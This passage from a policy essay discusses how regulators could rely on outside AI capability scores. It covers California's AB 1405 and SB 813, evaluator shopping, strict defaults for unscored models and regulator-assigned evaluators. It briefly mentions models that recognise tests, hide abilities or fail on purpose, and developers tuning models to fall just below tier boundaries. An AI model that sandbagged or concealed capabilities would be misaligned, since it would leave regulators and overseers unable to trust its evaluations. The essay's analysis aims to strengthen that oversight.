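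AB 1405 also restricts staff moves between evaluators and developers. An auditor can't assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the developer during the previous 12 months, and individuals can't seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that rule looks like a mistake, because Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts gave more generous ratings to their future employers in the months before they changed jobs.

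The most important change came in SB 813. Early drafts gave a developer a legal defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified its model. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but isn't bound by it, and nobody has to hire an evaluator. By the reasoning of Opp and colleagues, the early drafts would have created demand for lenient certificates. The final version avoids this but gives developers much less reason to pay for an assessment.

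AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An index such as Epoch's seems to fall outside it, because the index isn't produced for a client and doesn't involve checking controls. If a regulator wanted to base tiers on such an index, it couldn't use California's accreditation rules to judge whether the index was any good.

Anthropic's framework describes the danger of "evaluator shopping" and offers several remedies, but the draft bill contained few of them. It let evaluators certify themselves, which Hashim contrasts with the licensing in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who expects auditors under such a law to compete by offering the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price.

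According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that it would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz's larger worry is that the company would pick the evaluator, which would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

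Some scholars want private overseers to compete. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and each company must hire one of them. Competition could produce better and cheaper tests than a government would design. But it can also produce the leniency that Becker and Milbourn reported, unless the government can tell when a private regulator is failing. With credit ratings, supervisors could tell when an agency was failing by counting defaults.

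There is also a shortage of evaluators. OpenAI published a proposed federal framework in June 2026 that depends on outside assessors, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet.

### Rules for using an outside score

#### Put unscored models in a strict tier

Basel's anomaly arose because being unrated was better than being badly rated. In the four invented tiers from the discussion of floors, duties cost €2 million, €5 million, €12 million and €25 million, and we can assume that a score costs €1 million. If unscored models went into tier 2, nobody with a tier 3 or tier 4 model would ask for a score. If they went into tier 4, the developer of a tier 3 model would pay €13 million with a score and €25 million without one, so it would get the model scored.

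A strict default is hardest to justify for a small firm with a harmless model. A €1 million evaluation fee would raise its costs by half, and if it couldn't afford the fee or find an evaluator, it would face obligations costing €25 million. The Basel Committee couldn't impose a strict default on unrated companies because there were millions of them. An AI regulator could limit the rule to models above a compute threshold, which might be a few dozen a year, and pay for small developers' scores.

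The strict default also makes a lenient score more valuable. A developer that got a tier 4 model scored as tier 1 would save €3 million in duties if unscored models were placed in tier 2, and €23 million if they were placed in tier 4. A strict default would therefore be dangerous if developers could still choose their evaluators.

#### Don't let the developer choose the evaluator

Even honest evaluators can produce a wrong result if the developer can pick among them. For example, a strict tier might start at a score of 150, and a model's true score might be 152. Each evaluator is right on average but makes random errors with a standard deviation of about three points.

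| How the score is chosen | Chance that the model escapes the tier |
|---|---|
| One evaluator, assigned by the regulator | 25% |
| The lowest of three, chosen by the developer | 58% |
| The lowest of five, chosen by the developer | 77% |
| The average of three | 12% |

Assigning an evaluator at random, instead of letting the developer choose among three, more than halves the developer's chance of escaping, and averaging three scores halves it again. But averaging works only if the evaluators make different mistakes. If all three use the same public benchmarks, or the model recognises all three tests, the average will be as wrong as each score. The regulator should therefore assign evaluators who use different methods.

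Assignment also has drawbacks. An evaluator with guaranteed work has less reason to improve, so the regulator would have to rate the evaluators and drop the worst, as Anthropic suggests. A pooled levy on developers could pay the evaluators. The insurance case shows that officials can still choose a lenient formula even when they have a good assessment.

#### Score the released model and disclose every attempt

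Bolton and colleagues recommend that borrowers pay for a rating before they see it, and that the agency publish every rating it produces. For AI, the same rules would extend advance registration from a developer's own tests to tests run by outsiders, so a developer couldn't withdraw 26 results and keep one. The score would apply only to the exact version customers get, which would have exposed the gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

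Neither requirement stops a developer from running public benchmarks in its own offices as often as it likes and adjusting the model until it scores just below a boundary, much as banks adjusted CDOs. The evaluator would need to use unpublished questions and replace them regularly. It should also fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks before testing it, because a little training usually restores a hidden ability.

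#### Use the cautious end of the range

A developer shouldn't get the same relief for a score with a wide margin of error as for a precise one. If a strict tier started at a time horizon of eight hours, Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen below it by METR's central estimate but inside it by the upper end of the range, which was above 20 hours. Assigning tiers by the upper end gives the developer a reason to pay for more testing and to give evaluators better access, since both can narrow the range.

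For the newest models, the range may stay wide however much the developer spends, because nobody has written enough hard tasks. Those models would all start in the strict tier, which is reasonable because people understand them least. The rule doesn't help with a model that fails on purpose, because the statistical range assumes the model was trying.

#### Keep the link between score and tier in the regulator's hands

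A law that named the Artificial Analysis index and a score of 60 would have let a private company change developers' legal duties by updating its tests. It would also have given developers and investors a reason to pressure that company. Basel II avoided part of this problem by having supervisors decide which risk weight each agency's ratings corresponded to. An AI regulator could similarly decide which duties each index's scores corresponded to, and revise that mapping whenever an index changed.

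Supervisors based their mapping on defaults, and AI has no equivalent. The regulator could instead check scores against its own tests. Suppose an evaluator places 20 models below the strict biology tier, and a government institute tests five of them, chosen at random, and finds that two belong in it. The regulator would have good reason to move that evaluator's boundary or stop accepting its scores. Five tests a year would be a modest job for an institute with £66 million, though it would need the legal power to get the models.

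As with pretraining loss, a strong result is better evidence that a model has a capability than a weak result is that it lacks one. Completing a difficult hacking task shows that a model has the skill, unless it cheated or had seen the answer. A regulator could therefore move a model up a tier based on one well-run outside test, but require several assigned evaluators to agree before moving it down.
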